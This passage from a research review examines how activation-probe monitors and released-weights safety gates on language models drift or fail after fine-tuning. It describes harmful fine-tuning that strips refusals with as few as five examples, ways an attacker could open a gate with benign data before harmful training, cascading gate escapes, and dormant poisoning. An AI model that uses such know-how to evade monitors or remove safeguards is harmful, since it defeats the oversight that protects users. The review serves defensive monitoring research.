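Public releases differ in too many ways to show which training data cause the problem. Shire and Kim therefore fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, with LoRA on Alpaca's everyday instructions and on two datasets for teaching models to avoid harmful answers, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured the frozen threshold after 25, 100 and 400 training steps, with 16 examples per step.

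The table gives the false-positive rate at the worst layer, which should be 1% at the chosen threshold, and the change in the share of harmful prompts caught at the layer selected for the probe.

| Training data | Worst rate, 25 steps | Worst rate, 100 steps | Change in harmful prompts caught, 25 / 100 / 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.6% | 1.4% | +4 / +3 / +3 points |
| HH-harmless | 34% | 12% | +38 / +22 / +21 points |
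| PKU-SafeRLHF | 21% | 10% | +27 / +11 / +19 points |

The threshold missed its target by five to seven times as much after safety training as after general training, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. An existing monitor may therefore start raising false alarms after developers fine-tune the model to make it safer.

The geometry suggests why. A probe reacts only to movement along its direction, and in all nine runs the average harmless prompt moved almost at right angles to it. But the movements were long, so even a small component along the probe's direction could matter. The shift along the probe, calculated by multiplying the length of each movement by the cosine of its angle, was at most about 0.05 standard deviations of the activations for Alpaca and between 0.8 and 3.5 for the two safety collections. These shifts were towards the harmful side. Shire and Kim suggest that safety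 training moves harmless prompts in that direction, though they present this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause.

The error was largest after 25 steps for all three collections, and further training did not increase it, although the researchers had predicted that it would grow with the number of steps. A developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune on 400 examples is too small to matter.

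Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the evaluation set, 55 of them by step 25 and 763 by step 400. Shire and Kim found that the threshold still did worse with HH-harmless than with Alpaca after they removed the overlapping prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap and shows the same pattern, so the conclusion doesn't depend on HH-harmless. However, the evidence comes from one base model and a single training run for each collection, and the collections differ in style and format as well as in subject.

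### What AUROC finds and what it misses

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests whether a frozen probe still ranks prompts well after the model is updated. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that the model should refuse. The updates were several kinds of quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, and several kinds of LoRA fine-tuning. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations.

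In this study, a probe has a "big drop" if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and it fails outright if its AUROC ends below 0.70.

| Update | Big drop | Outright failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | 54% | 14% |

Big drops were also much more common for some types of probe than for others. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes had a big drop, compared with 36% of the harmfulness probes and 8% of the refusal probes.

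In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) report similar losses after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using a few hundred examples from BeaverTails. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of standard probes fell by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

These results are hard to reconcile with Shire and Kim's nearly constant AUROC. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases or nine LoRA runs counts as stale. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference from their records, since the models, data and tasks all differ. Part of it may come from which activations the probes used. Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens and report the layer where the probe worked best, whereas Duan used only the last token and weighted six layers equally.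 In Shire and Kim's own data, AUROC fell by up to 0.11 at other layers, and by 0.048 in one update when they used the last position. Choosing a good layer and averaging over tokens may make a probe's ranking more stable, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

AUROC can reveal that the ranking of scores has deteriorated, as Duan often found, but not that a threshold is wrong because the scores shifted together. Across all layers in Shire and Kim's first phase, a check based on Duan's criteria flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two.

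Duan does report one measure closer to a threshold, the share of harmful prompts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. For harmfulness probes, it fell by a median of 10 percentage points. But calculating it involves choosing a new cut-off for the updated model, so it doesn't show how the old cut-off would have performed. It is also coarse, because the test sets held at most about 150 harmless prompts, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

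For the same reason, Duan's good results for quantization suggest that the ranking holds up, but they are weak evidence about a fixed cut-off. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous 2026 submission in which a harm probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold fell after pruning, which compresses a model by removing some of its weights. A developer who compresses a model would need to measure the false-positive rate again.

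### Continued training with the gate in place

When a gate is built into released weights, every fine-tuning example that passes it changes the layers that compute the hidden states it scores, while the matrix *W* and the threshold stay fixed. Ordinary, good-faith fine-tuning is therefore enough to move the scores relative to the threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the threshold holds after fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B with the BeaverTails gate. They froze the strict threshold, at which 79% of safe samples had passed, and continued training at three learning rates.

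| Learning rate | Safe samples that pass at the end | Harmful samples blocked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 100% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 59% | 100% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 0% |

At the lowest rate, almost nothing changed. At the middle rate, which the main attack experiments also used, the gate still blocked all the harmful samples, but the share of safe samples it blocked rose from about one in five at the start to about two in five by the end. A user with similar safe examples would have lost the training signal from the same share of them.

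At the highest learning rate, the gate stopped blocking anything within the first few measurements Huang and colleagues took. Since low scores mean harmful here, every score must have ended up above the threshold. A small rise can be enough, because the threshold in this setting is only about 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues say the separation between harmful and safe samples collapsed, but the two percentages alone can't confirm this, because they would be the same if all the scores had risen and kept their order. Either way, the frozen threshold no longer protects the model. Since the person doing the fine-tuning chooses the learning rate, they could use harmless data to open the gate before starting on harmful data.

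The paper describes this experiment in two ways, so it is unclear how to classify it. According to the main text, a small fraction of unfamiliar harmful samples falls beyond the threshold. According to the appendix that reports the results, the training data are benign but differ from the calibration data. If the appendix is right, harmless training alone can disable the gate. But if the main text is right and the training data included the unfamiliar harmful samples, those samples may have caused some of the damage. The experiment also used only one model and one collection of harmful samples, so the learning rates at which the gate changed may not apply to other models or data.

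Huang and colleagues report more encouraging results from separate runs that trained the last five layers on Alpaca at the middle learning rate for four passes through the data. Safe pass rates stayed at or near 100% in five of the six settings and above 75% in the sixth. But they adjusted the threshold at every checkpoint to keep blocking 95% of the harmful samples. The runs therefore show that a good threshold still existed after harmless training, which is closer to what AUROC measures, but not whether the original threshold still worked.

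The adjustments to the threshold suggest that a fixed one would have worked less well. For Qwen3-14B, the threshold needed to block 95% of harmful samples rose during training with all three harmful collections, so one frozen at the start would have blocked fewer than 95% by the end. The threshold rose mostly early in training and then levelled off, which is why Huang and colleagues propose a round of harmless fine-tuning before the provider fixes the final value. That would help if later users trained on similar data in a similar way, but the provider can't control what they do.

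## What happens to the threshold when the model is trained on harmful data?

Ordinary updates change a detector's scores as a side effect, but an attacker who trains a model on harmful data deliberately changes how it responds to harmful requests, and needs very little data to do so. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful question-answer pairs. The table shows how often the models refused requests from AdvBench, a separate public collection of harmful prompts, before and after this training. The ranges cover repeated runs with different random seeds.

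| Model | Harmful examples | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100 | 99–100% | 0–2% |

These example counts aren't exact minimums. Five was the smallest number the researchers tried, and ten examples removed OLMo 2 13B's refusals in one set of runs but not in another. The models also gave harmful answers, rather than just dropping their usual refusal phrases. After the models were trained on 100 examples, Llama Guard 3 rated between 84% and 98% of their answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

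### A probe that still ranks but no longer flags

To test how this training affects a frozen detector, Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on each clean model to separate 200 harmful from 200 harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and cut-offs to the same prompts in the models trained on 100 harmful examples. Six models, four layers and three seeds gave 72 cases.

After training on harmful data, the AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995. Accuracy at the fixed threshold ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cases. Since half the prompts were harmful, a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.50. As with ordinary updates, scores can move past a fixed threshold together while keeping much of their order. Accuracy was lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

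Judging by the accuracy figures, the scores fell after training on harmful data. In a further test with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the frozen threshold's accuracy fell as low as 0.33 or 0.34 at some layers of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A detector that flags nothing would get one third of these prompts right, so the probes must have missed nearly every harmful prompt. In Shire and Kim's experiments, safety training raised the scores, and false alarms multiplied.

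The ranking held up better in some cases than in others. An AUROC of 0.750 is a real loss for a probe scored on the prompts it was trained on. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.834 to 0.846, and the frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases. That comparison favours the probes, because only the word classifier was scored on prompts it had not seen. A fairer test on Llama-3.1-8B used separate prompts for training, calibration and testing. There, the frozen probes' AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, against 0.813 for the word classifier, so the weakest probe was only slightly better than the word classifier.

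A developer with good intentions can cause the same failure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model to lower a fixed probe's harm score. This moved the model's harmful answers across the probe's boundary, although harmful and harmless answers stayed separable.

### Moving the cut-off back

If the scores have shifted across the threshold, a developer can reset it. Lee and colleagues tried choosing a new threshold using only harmless prompts. They left each probe unchanged, scored 100 harmless prompts on the attacked model, and set the threshold so that 5% of those prompts would be flagged. They then tested it on the 200 harmful prompts and 100 other harmless ones.

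Accuracy after this recalibration ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 across four models. Flagging no prompts would give 0.33 on this test, and flagging every prompt would give 0.67. The best probes therefore recovered almost completely, while the worst were less accurate than flagging every prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, recalibration raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in four.

The test with separate prompts gives a better idea of what a developer could expect. Recalibration raised mean balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed, from 0.602 to 0.713. That's useful for a monitor that had been close to guessing. However, the false-positive rate after recalibration was between 4% and 9%, which means that the probes still missed roughly half of the harmful prompts on average.

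The recovery may have been incomplete partly because the scores of some harmful and harmless prompts now overlap, and a new threshold can't separate them. Shire and Kim cite work by Varshney on constructed scores, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but only a minority of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Lee and colleagues' results look like a mixture of a shift and a weaker signal.

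Recalibration can also make detection slightly worse. It lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points on a copy of the model trained on harmless data. This is likely because the original threshold balanced false alarms against missed harm, whereas the new rule sets only the false-alarm rate.

### Detecting harm doesn't restore refusal

A probe only reads a model's activations, so resetting its threshold doesn't change how the model answers. After the attack, the models complied with nearly all the harmful requests, even though their activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

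Lee and colleagues found that most of this separation exists before safety training. They trained new probes on three base models, which had no alignment training, and on the chat models built from them. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. A model can carry information about whether a prompt is harmful and still answer the prompt. A high AUROC after harmful fine-tuning therefore suggests that a monitor can still be built, but it isn't evidence that any of the model's safety training has survived.

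A company that hosts the model can set its own software to block any request the monitor flags, regardless of how the model would have answered. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the monitor.

Editing the weights can sometimes restore refusal. Lee and colleagues compared the attacked weights with the originals and removed the two largest components of the change. On four models, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. The repair was much weaker when the harmful training ran for longer. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal then returned to only about a third of its original rate. The repair failed completely against an attacker who trained with it in mind.

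The researchers also tested whether a detector could predict when the repair would fail. The detector scored the weight change itself, and they set its threshold to flag 5% of 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B. It flagged only 3 of the 14 fine-tunes on which the repair failed. As with thresholds on prompts, controlling the false-alarm rate on harmless fine-tunes did not ensure that the detector would catch harmful ones.

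### Defences that weaken as training continues

Because refusals are hard to restore, many researchers try to protect them before release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined fifteen such defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each prepares the model for a limited attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change by a bounded amount, some remove information from its activations on harmful text, and some simulate a short attack. Others make the model lose general ability as it learns harmful behaviour, so that a successful attacker ends up with a useless model. Once the weights are public, nothing enforces these protections, and an attacker can keep training until the model has changed more than the defence prepared it for.

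The researchers tested six of the defences, including Booster, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three epochs, at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 held-out harmful prompts, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

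The model's harmfulness score was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the score began to rise within the first epoch, at about the same point as in the undefended model. After three epochs on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

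The results were less uniform on other models. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while its activations are being disturbed. With Vaccine, the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model's general ability improved over the same run. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training destroy general ability, but it did so only partly on Zephyr-7B. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 57% to 50%.

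The clearest exception was VAA, which gives extra weight during alignment to the examples a model forgets most easily. With VAA, Zephyr-7B's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But at release, the defended model answered only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 66% for the undefended one, so users would have a less accurate model even if nobody attacked it.

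These runs used one harmful dataset and a single seed per setting. Their 9,000 examples are about ninety times as many as Huang and colleagues allow their attacker, so a defence that fails here might still hold against someone with only 100. Still, the results show that a low attack success rate after a short attack is weak evidence that the rate would stay low in a longer one. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend measuring harmfulness throughout training instead of at a single stopping point.

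Freezing part of the model is a more lasting protection, because further training can't change the frozen layers, but it may protect the wrong part. Lee and colleagues located the layers at which restoring the clean model's activations brought refusals back, froze every layer up to that depth, and repeated the attack. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to at most 4% on all six models by changing the layers that weren't frozen.

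Freezing part of the model helped when less of the training data was harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, when 5 of the 100 training examples were harmful, the partly frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend freezing to protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not as a defense against someone who chooses how many to include.

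### What happens when some examples escape the gate

The gate for released weights also stays in place during training. Unlike freezing, which protects some layers from all examples, the gate protects all the layers below it, but only from the examples that the threshold covers. If the threshold covers every example that the attacker uses, no gradient reaches those layers, so longer training makes no difference and the gradual erosion that Zloczower and colleagues found doesn't apply.

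Huang and colleagues identify partial coverage as the main weakness of their method. If some harmful examples escape the gate, the problem can grow:

1. An example that scores above the threshold sends its gradient to the layers below.
2. Those layers change, and with them the hidden states of every other example, including those that the gate has blocked so far.
3. The gate's matrix *W* and its threshold stay fixed, so some of the blocked examples may now score above the threshold.
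4. These examples then send gradients too, and the layers change further.

Huang and colleagues describe this as a gradual deformation of the geometry that the gate relies on. The formula for the score suggests why blocked examples would tend to move towards the threshold. Suppose a harmful example from the build set has *hW* = 0, so its score is zero, and training moves its hidden state from *h* to *h* + *d*. Its new score is

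‖(*h* + *d*)*W*‖ / ‖*h* + *d*‖ = ‖*dW*‖ / ‖*h* + *d*‖.

This can't be less than zero, so the score either stays the same or rises. The provider chose *W* to give the build examples the lowest scores possible, so those scores can hardly fall any further. The argument is weaker for calibration examples, because scores well above zero can rise or fall.

The earlier three-dimensional example shows how escapes could spread. Its gate has a threshold of 0.10 and blocks three harmful states, but an unfamiliar harmful state escapes with a score of 0.74. Suppose training on the unfamiliar example adds 0.06 to the third number of every harmful state, and further training adds another 0.06. Both increases are made up. Scores in bold are above the threshold.

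| Harmful state at release | Score at release | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | **0.74** | **0.79** | **0.82** |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.10 | **0.16** | **0.22** |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | **0.16** |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.06 | **0.12** |

One example gets past the gate at first, then two, then all four. Huang and colleagues' thresholds were far lower than 0.10, so a much smaller movement could open a real gate. But the blocked examples could stay blocked if the attacker stops early, or if the unfamiliar examples mostly move the hidden states in directions that *W* ignores.

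The harmful examples that get through the gate may be enough for an attack to work, even if their number doesn't grow during training. If a gate blocks 95% of new harmful examples, about five of an attacker's 100 will get through, and Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with five harmful examples. The comparison is loose because Lee and colleagues attacked the chat version of the model and trained parts of every layer, while Huang and colleagues trained only the last five layers. The five that get through may also be unusual or barely harmful, and so teach the model less. Under the strict policy with 100 calibration samples, about one new harmful example in 100 would get through on average, which is fewer than Lee and colleagues tested.

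Harmful examples are easier for the gate to block when they are in the data by accident. If 50 of a customer's 1,000 examples are harmful and the gate blocks 95% of them, only two or three will reach the layers below, and nobody will have chosen those to evade the gate.

### The missing attack

Huang and colleagues use the term "conditional persistence" for whether the gate remains effective under continued harmful training after some harmful examples have escaped. Their experiments don't settle whether the gate has this property. In the main attack, the reference set covered all the attacker's data. In the experiments with harmless training data, they leave harmful fine-tuning aside on the grounds that its outcome depends on whether the harmful examples stay blocked, which a new attack would have to test.

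The most relevant experiment used a frozen threshold at three learning rates, but it is unclear whether the training data included harmful examples that escaped blocking. If it did, the full blocking at the two lower rates would mean that training on those examples had not caused the reference samples to escape too. If the data were entirely harmless, the experiment gives no evidence about escapes.

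Even in the first case, Huang and colleagues report only how many samples the gate passed and blocked, not how often the model answered harmful requests afterwards. Even if the gate kept blocking its reference samples, training on the harmful examples it missed could still have made the model harmful.

The paper therefore does not clearly describe an attack that uses harmful data from outside the reference set. Such an experiment is needed to test whether a threshold fixed at release can withstand an attacker who uses new examples.

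## Can the threshold be checked and re-set after release?

Someone can repair a drifted threshold only if they have access to the updated model and a reason to keep the threshold working. A company that hosts a model has both. It can run stored prompts through each new version, measure how the scores have changed and reset the threshold. A developer that has published its weights can't do this for the copies that other people fine-tune, because it never sees them. A well-meaning user could re-score prompts on their own copy, but is assumed to be unable to change the component that holds the gate's threshold. A hostile user has no reason to repair the threshold.

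Shire and Kim study a host that, after an update, has the new weights, the harmless prompts that set the old threshold, those prompts' old scores, and unlabeled current traffic. The host doesn't know what data went into the update or when the next one will arrive, and nobody labels new prompts for it.

### Estimating the new false-alarm rate

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only the stored harmless prompts:

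1. Take the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the prompts' scores on the old model.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model, leave the probe unchanged, and take the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed, and calculate the share of each that lies above the frozen threshold *T*.
4. Divide the new share by the old one.

In symbols, the ratio is

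*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises a flag if the estimated false-positive rate has at least doubled (*G* ≥ 2) or fallen by at least half (*G* ≤ 0.5).

Suppose the old scores have mean −5 and standard deviation 2, and the threshold is −0.35. The threshold is then 2.325 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is 1%. If an update raises the mean to −4.6, the threshold is only 2.125 standard deviations above it and the estimated rate becomes 1.7%, which is too small a change to raise a flag. If the update also raises the standard deviation to 2.2, the estimated rate becomes 2.7% and the check raises a flag.

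The developer could also count how many stored prompts now cross the threshold. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count starts at about ten, so a few prompts can change the result. An estimate from the mean and standard deviation uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they are normally distributed. Part of the error from that assumption should cancel, because it affects both shares.

Shire and Kim tested several checks on the updates in their first phase, reading every second layer instead of only the best one. This gave 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. On an average split of the prompts, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. These are the "damaged" combinations in the table.

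| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate (*G*) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It detected the most damage, but it also raised a false alarm in nearly half of the undamaged combinations. It responds to a change anywhere in the distribution, including among prompts that score far below the threshold. A developer who used it would spend a lot of time on updates that had done no harm.

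Comparing the two models' activations directly doesn't work well either. Linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similar two models' internal states are, stayed at or above 0.99 at every layer for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, even though the false-positive rate more than tripled.

The direct count is sometimes wrong too, because Shire and Kim measured the damage on a separate set of prompts. When each rate is based on about ten prompts, two samples from the same source can differ by chance.

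In Qwen2.5-7B, the check based on the estimated rate found on average only one of about three damaged layers. It is also less reliable when scores fall. When Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores by various amounts, the check still flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the undamaged ones. At least four in five of these false alarms came from downward shifts.

All these checks except the AUROC one use only harmless prompts, so they can't measure whether the probe catches fewer harmful prompts. Measuring this drop requires labelled harmful prompts that the developer has set aside.

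### Re-setting the threshold

To re-set the threshold, the developer scores the stored prompts on the updated model and again picks the lowest cut-off that flags no more than 1% of them. The probe does not change. In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh harmless prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

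These figures are averages over many splits, but a developer re-sets the threshold with one set of prompts. The sampling error calculated for 1,000 prompts still applies, so the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.6%. For a firmer limit, the developer could apply Tong and colleagues' rule to the new scores. To keep the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores instead of the tenth. The expected false-positive rate would then be about 0.5%, and the probe would catch fewer harmful prompts.

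The procedure takes little compute because it runs the stored prompts through the updated model only once. But the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and the prompts must resemble those the system receives. Shire and Kim cite *The Base Case*, which re-set thresholds in a similar way and found that the false-positive rate stayed off target when the harmless inputs came from a different population. The developer must also prevent others from altering the stored set. In Shire and Kim's tests, contaminating 1% of it reduced the share of harmful prompts flagged to at most 1.7%.

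### Why detection may not return to its old level

Re-setting the threshold uses only the scores of harmless prompts. The share of harmful prompts that the probe then catches depends on how far their scores lie above the harmless ones on the updated model. If the update moved every score by the same amount, re-setting the threshold restores both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. If the update also brought the two groups of scores closer together, the probe catches a smaller share of harmful prompts than before.

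In the earlier example with normal distributions, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update reduces the distance between the two means from 3 to 2.8, and the developer re-sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts again, it catches 68% of harmful ones. Detection falls by seven percentage points, but AUROC, which measures ranking, falls only from 0.983 to 0.976.

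This happened with the Mistral base-to-chat update. Detection dropped slightly on Aegis, as already described, and on WildGuardMix it fell from 71% of harmful prompts before the update to 63% after the re-set. In the other seven cases, detection after the re-set was close to or above its old level.

The loss can be much larger after harmful fine-tuning. In Lee, Lee and colleagues' experiments, recalibrated probes still missed about half of the harmful prompts. A false-positive rate that has returned to 1% therefore doesn't show that the monitor works as well as it used to.

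### Using live traffic instead

A developer that hasn't kept its prompts might try using recent traffic instead. Without labels it can't count false positives, but it can measure what share of traffic the old threshold flagged and choose a new threshold that flags the same share. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful. When the percentage of harmful prompts was the same before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target.

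The method fails when the percentage of harmful prompts changes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and that the old threshold flags 14 prompts, 4 harmful and 10 harmless. If 50 of the next 1,000 prompts are harmful, the new threshold still flags 14. Harmful prompts tend to have the highest scores, so most of the 14 are now harmful and false alarms nearly disappear. But even if all 14 are harmful, the other 36 harmful prompts get through.

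When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 12% to 31% of its target. In the seven Aegis cases, the probes caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts at the 5% share, and 4% to 5% at a 25% share. A wave of attacks around the time of an update would therefore make the monitor less sensitive while harmful prompts were more common.

Traffic causes the opposite problem in a repair called restandardisation. Before a probe scores an activation, it subtracts the mean of its training activations and divides by their standard deviation. Restandardisation recalculates the mean and standard deviation on the updated model. It worked fairly well with the probe's own training prompts, half of which were harmful, giving a false-positive rate 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on Aegis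 and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix, and in eight of the nine cases the result was worse than with no repair.

The average of the training prompts lies between the harmful and harmless groups, but the average of ordinary traffic lies close to the harmless group. When the probe measures from the ordinary-traffic average instead, every prompt appears more harmful.

### Mapping the activations back

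Realignment keeps the probe and the threshold fixed and changes the probe's input. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map that approximates the old activations from the new ones.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan reports that 111 of the 216 cases in a targeted set of tests needed repair, and that realignment repaired all of them. According to Shire and Kim, a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Realignment is useful when an update has damaged the ranking, which a new threshold can't fix. But this success criterion doesn't involve a threshold, so a repair that meets it can still leave the false-positive rate wrong.

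Shire and Kim measured that rate with two kinds of map. One used ridge regression, and the other, orthogonal Procrustes, can rotate and reflect the activations but can't stretch them. They tried both on the nine cases of each phase and on their nine LoRA fine-tunes. AUROC stayed acceptable everywhere, though it had hardly fallen before realignment. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and may have to re-set the threshold.

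### Calibrating a gate before release

The repairs above require the updated model and a threshold that the developer can still change, so a provider can't use them on a gate in published weights. The remaining option is Huang and colleagues' proposal to set the threshold only after a round of harmless fine-tuning.

In the Alpaca runs, the threshold moved early and then settled. If ordinary fine-tuning tends to shift the scores this way, the provider can allow for at least part of the shift.

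However, the training schedule may explain some of the stability. The runs used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, so the later steps would have changed the model less regardless of the data. A user who starts a new round of fine-tuning returns to a high learning rate and could cause another early shift. To test this, the researchers would need to fix the threshold after one round of harmless training, then run a second round on different data without changing the threshold.

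The effect also depends on which version of the model the provider publishes. If it publishes the fine-tuned version, the threshold fits the model at release, but users' training can move the scores. If it publishes the original version with the later threshold, the threshold allows for some change in the scores but fits less well at the start. On Qwen3-14B, the required threshold rose during training, so the later threshold would at first make the gate block more harmless examples than necessary.

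A provider could prepare the gate for more kinds of training by rehearsing with several datasets and learning rates and adopting the highest threshold that any of them required, but more harmless examples would then lose their gradient. This might not help at all at the highest learning rate that Huang and colleagues tried with a frozen threshold, because they report that harmful and safe scores were no longer separate there. If so, no single threshold would have worked. Rehearsing with harmless data also cannot show what happens after harmful examples from outside the reference set get past the gate.

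### Holding the model to a fixed record

Re-setting adjusts the threshold to fit the changed model. Someone who controls the fine-tuning can instead keep a fixed record of the released model's behavior and train the model to stay close to it.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against dormant poisoning, in which an attacker publishes a model that appears safe but becomes harmful when someone fine-tunes it on ordinary data. The defence starts with a record of 50 harmful requests and the released model's responses to them, such as refusals. Each request is paired with a harmless version. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link is paired with a request to open the official download page.

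At each training step, the software previews where the next update would take the model. It adds a penalty if the recorded response would become less likely for the harmful request than it was at release, or more likely for the harmless one. The quantity that training minimises is

task loss + μ · average of [max(0, ℓ′ − ℓ₀) + max(0, *m*₀ − *m*′)],

where ℓ is the loss on the recorded response to the harmful request (higher when the response is less likely), *m* is the loss on the same response to the harmless request, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The subscript 0 marks values from the released model, and the prime marks values from the previewed one. Because the comparison is always with the released model and not with the previous step, many small changes in the same direction can't go unnoticed.

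The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned Qwen3-4B on three tasks in a row. The table shows its attack success rate after each round.

| Training data | No defence | Original record throughout | New record each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 61.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 64.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Programming | 73.0% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The original record still worked in the third round. The model refused at most 5.6% of safe prompts at any stage, and it did slightly better on each task than the undefended model. When the researchers left out the harmless versions of the requests in the first round, refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 25.6%.

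The experiment suggests that a reference fixed at release can remain useful through several rounds of training if the training uses it. This protects the model's responses but not the scores of a separate probe, so a host would still need to re-measure the probe's false-positive rate. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers could add the same penalty, but the fine-tuning data were harmless in every round, so the results don't show how well the penalty would work if a customer supplied harmful examples.

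The penalty works only if the person running the training includes it. In Lee, Patil and colleagues' setting, that person is an honest user who has downloaded a model from an untrustworthy publisher. When the publisher is honest and the user is the attacker, the user can leave the penalty out.

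## How should held-out samples be used to test a frozen threshold?

A provider that publishes its weights can't correct a bad threshold afterwards, so it has to test the threshold before release on harmful samples that are new to the detector. These samples are easy to use up by accident, because a sample that helped to choose the threshold is no longer held out.

### Where the gate's spare samples went

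In their BeaverTails setting, Huang and colleagues left a second set of 100 harmful examples out of the build set, which could have served as a proper harmful test set. They then used these examples to help set the threshold, so they had no unused harmful examples left to test it on.

The same examples also seem to have been used to measure attack success. The BeaverTails rates, such as 0.215 and 0.035, are all multiples of 1/200, which is consistent with testing on the 200 examples in the reference set.

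Using half of the second hundred examples to set the threshold and the other half to test it would have avoided the problem. If the gate had blocked all fifty test examples, the result would have supported a block rate of at least 94% on new examples from BeaverTails, with 95% confidence. In an appendix on larger build sets, Huang and colleagues write that they also measured the block rate on held-out harmful samples, which is what such a test should report, but they give no value in the text.

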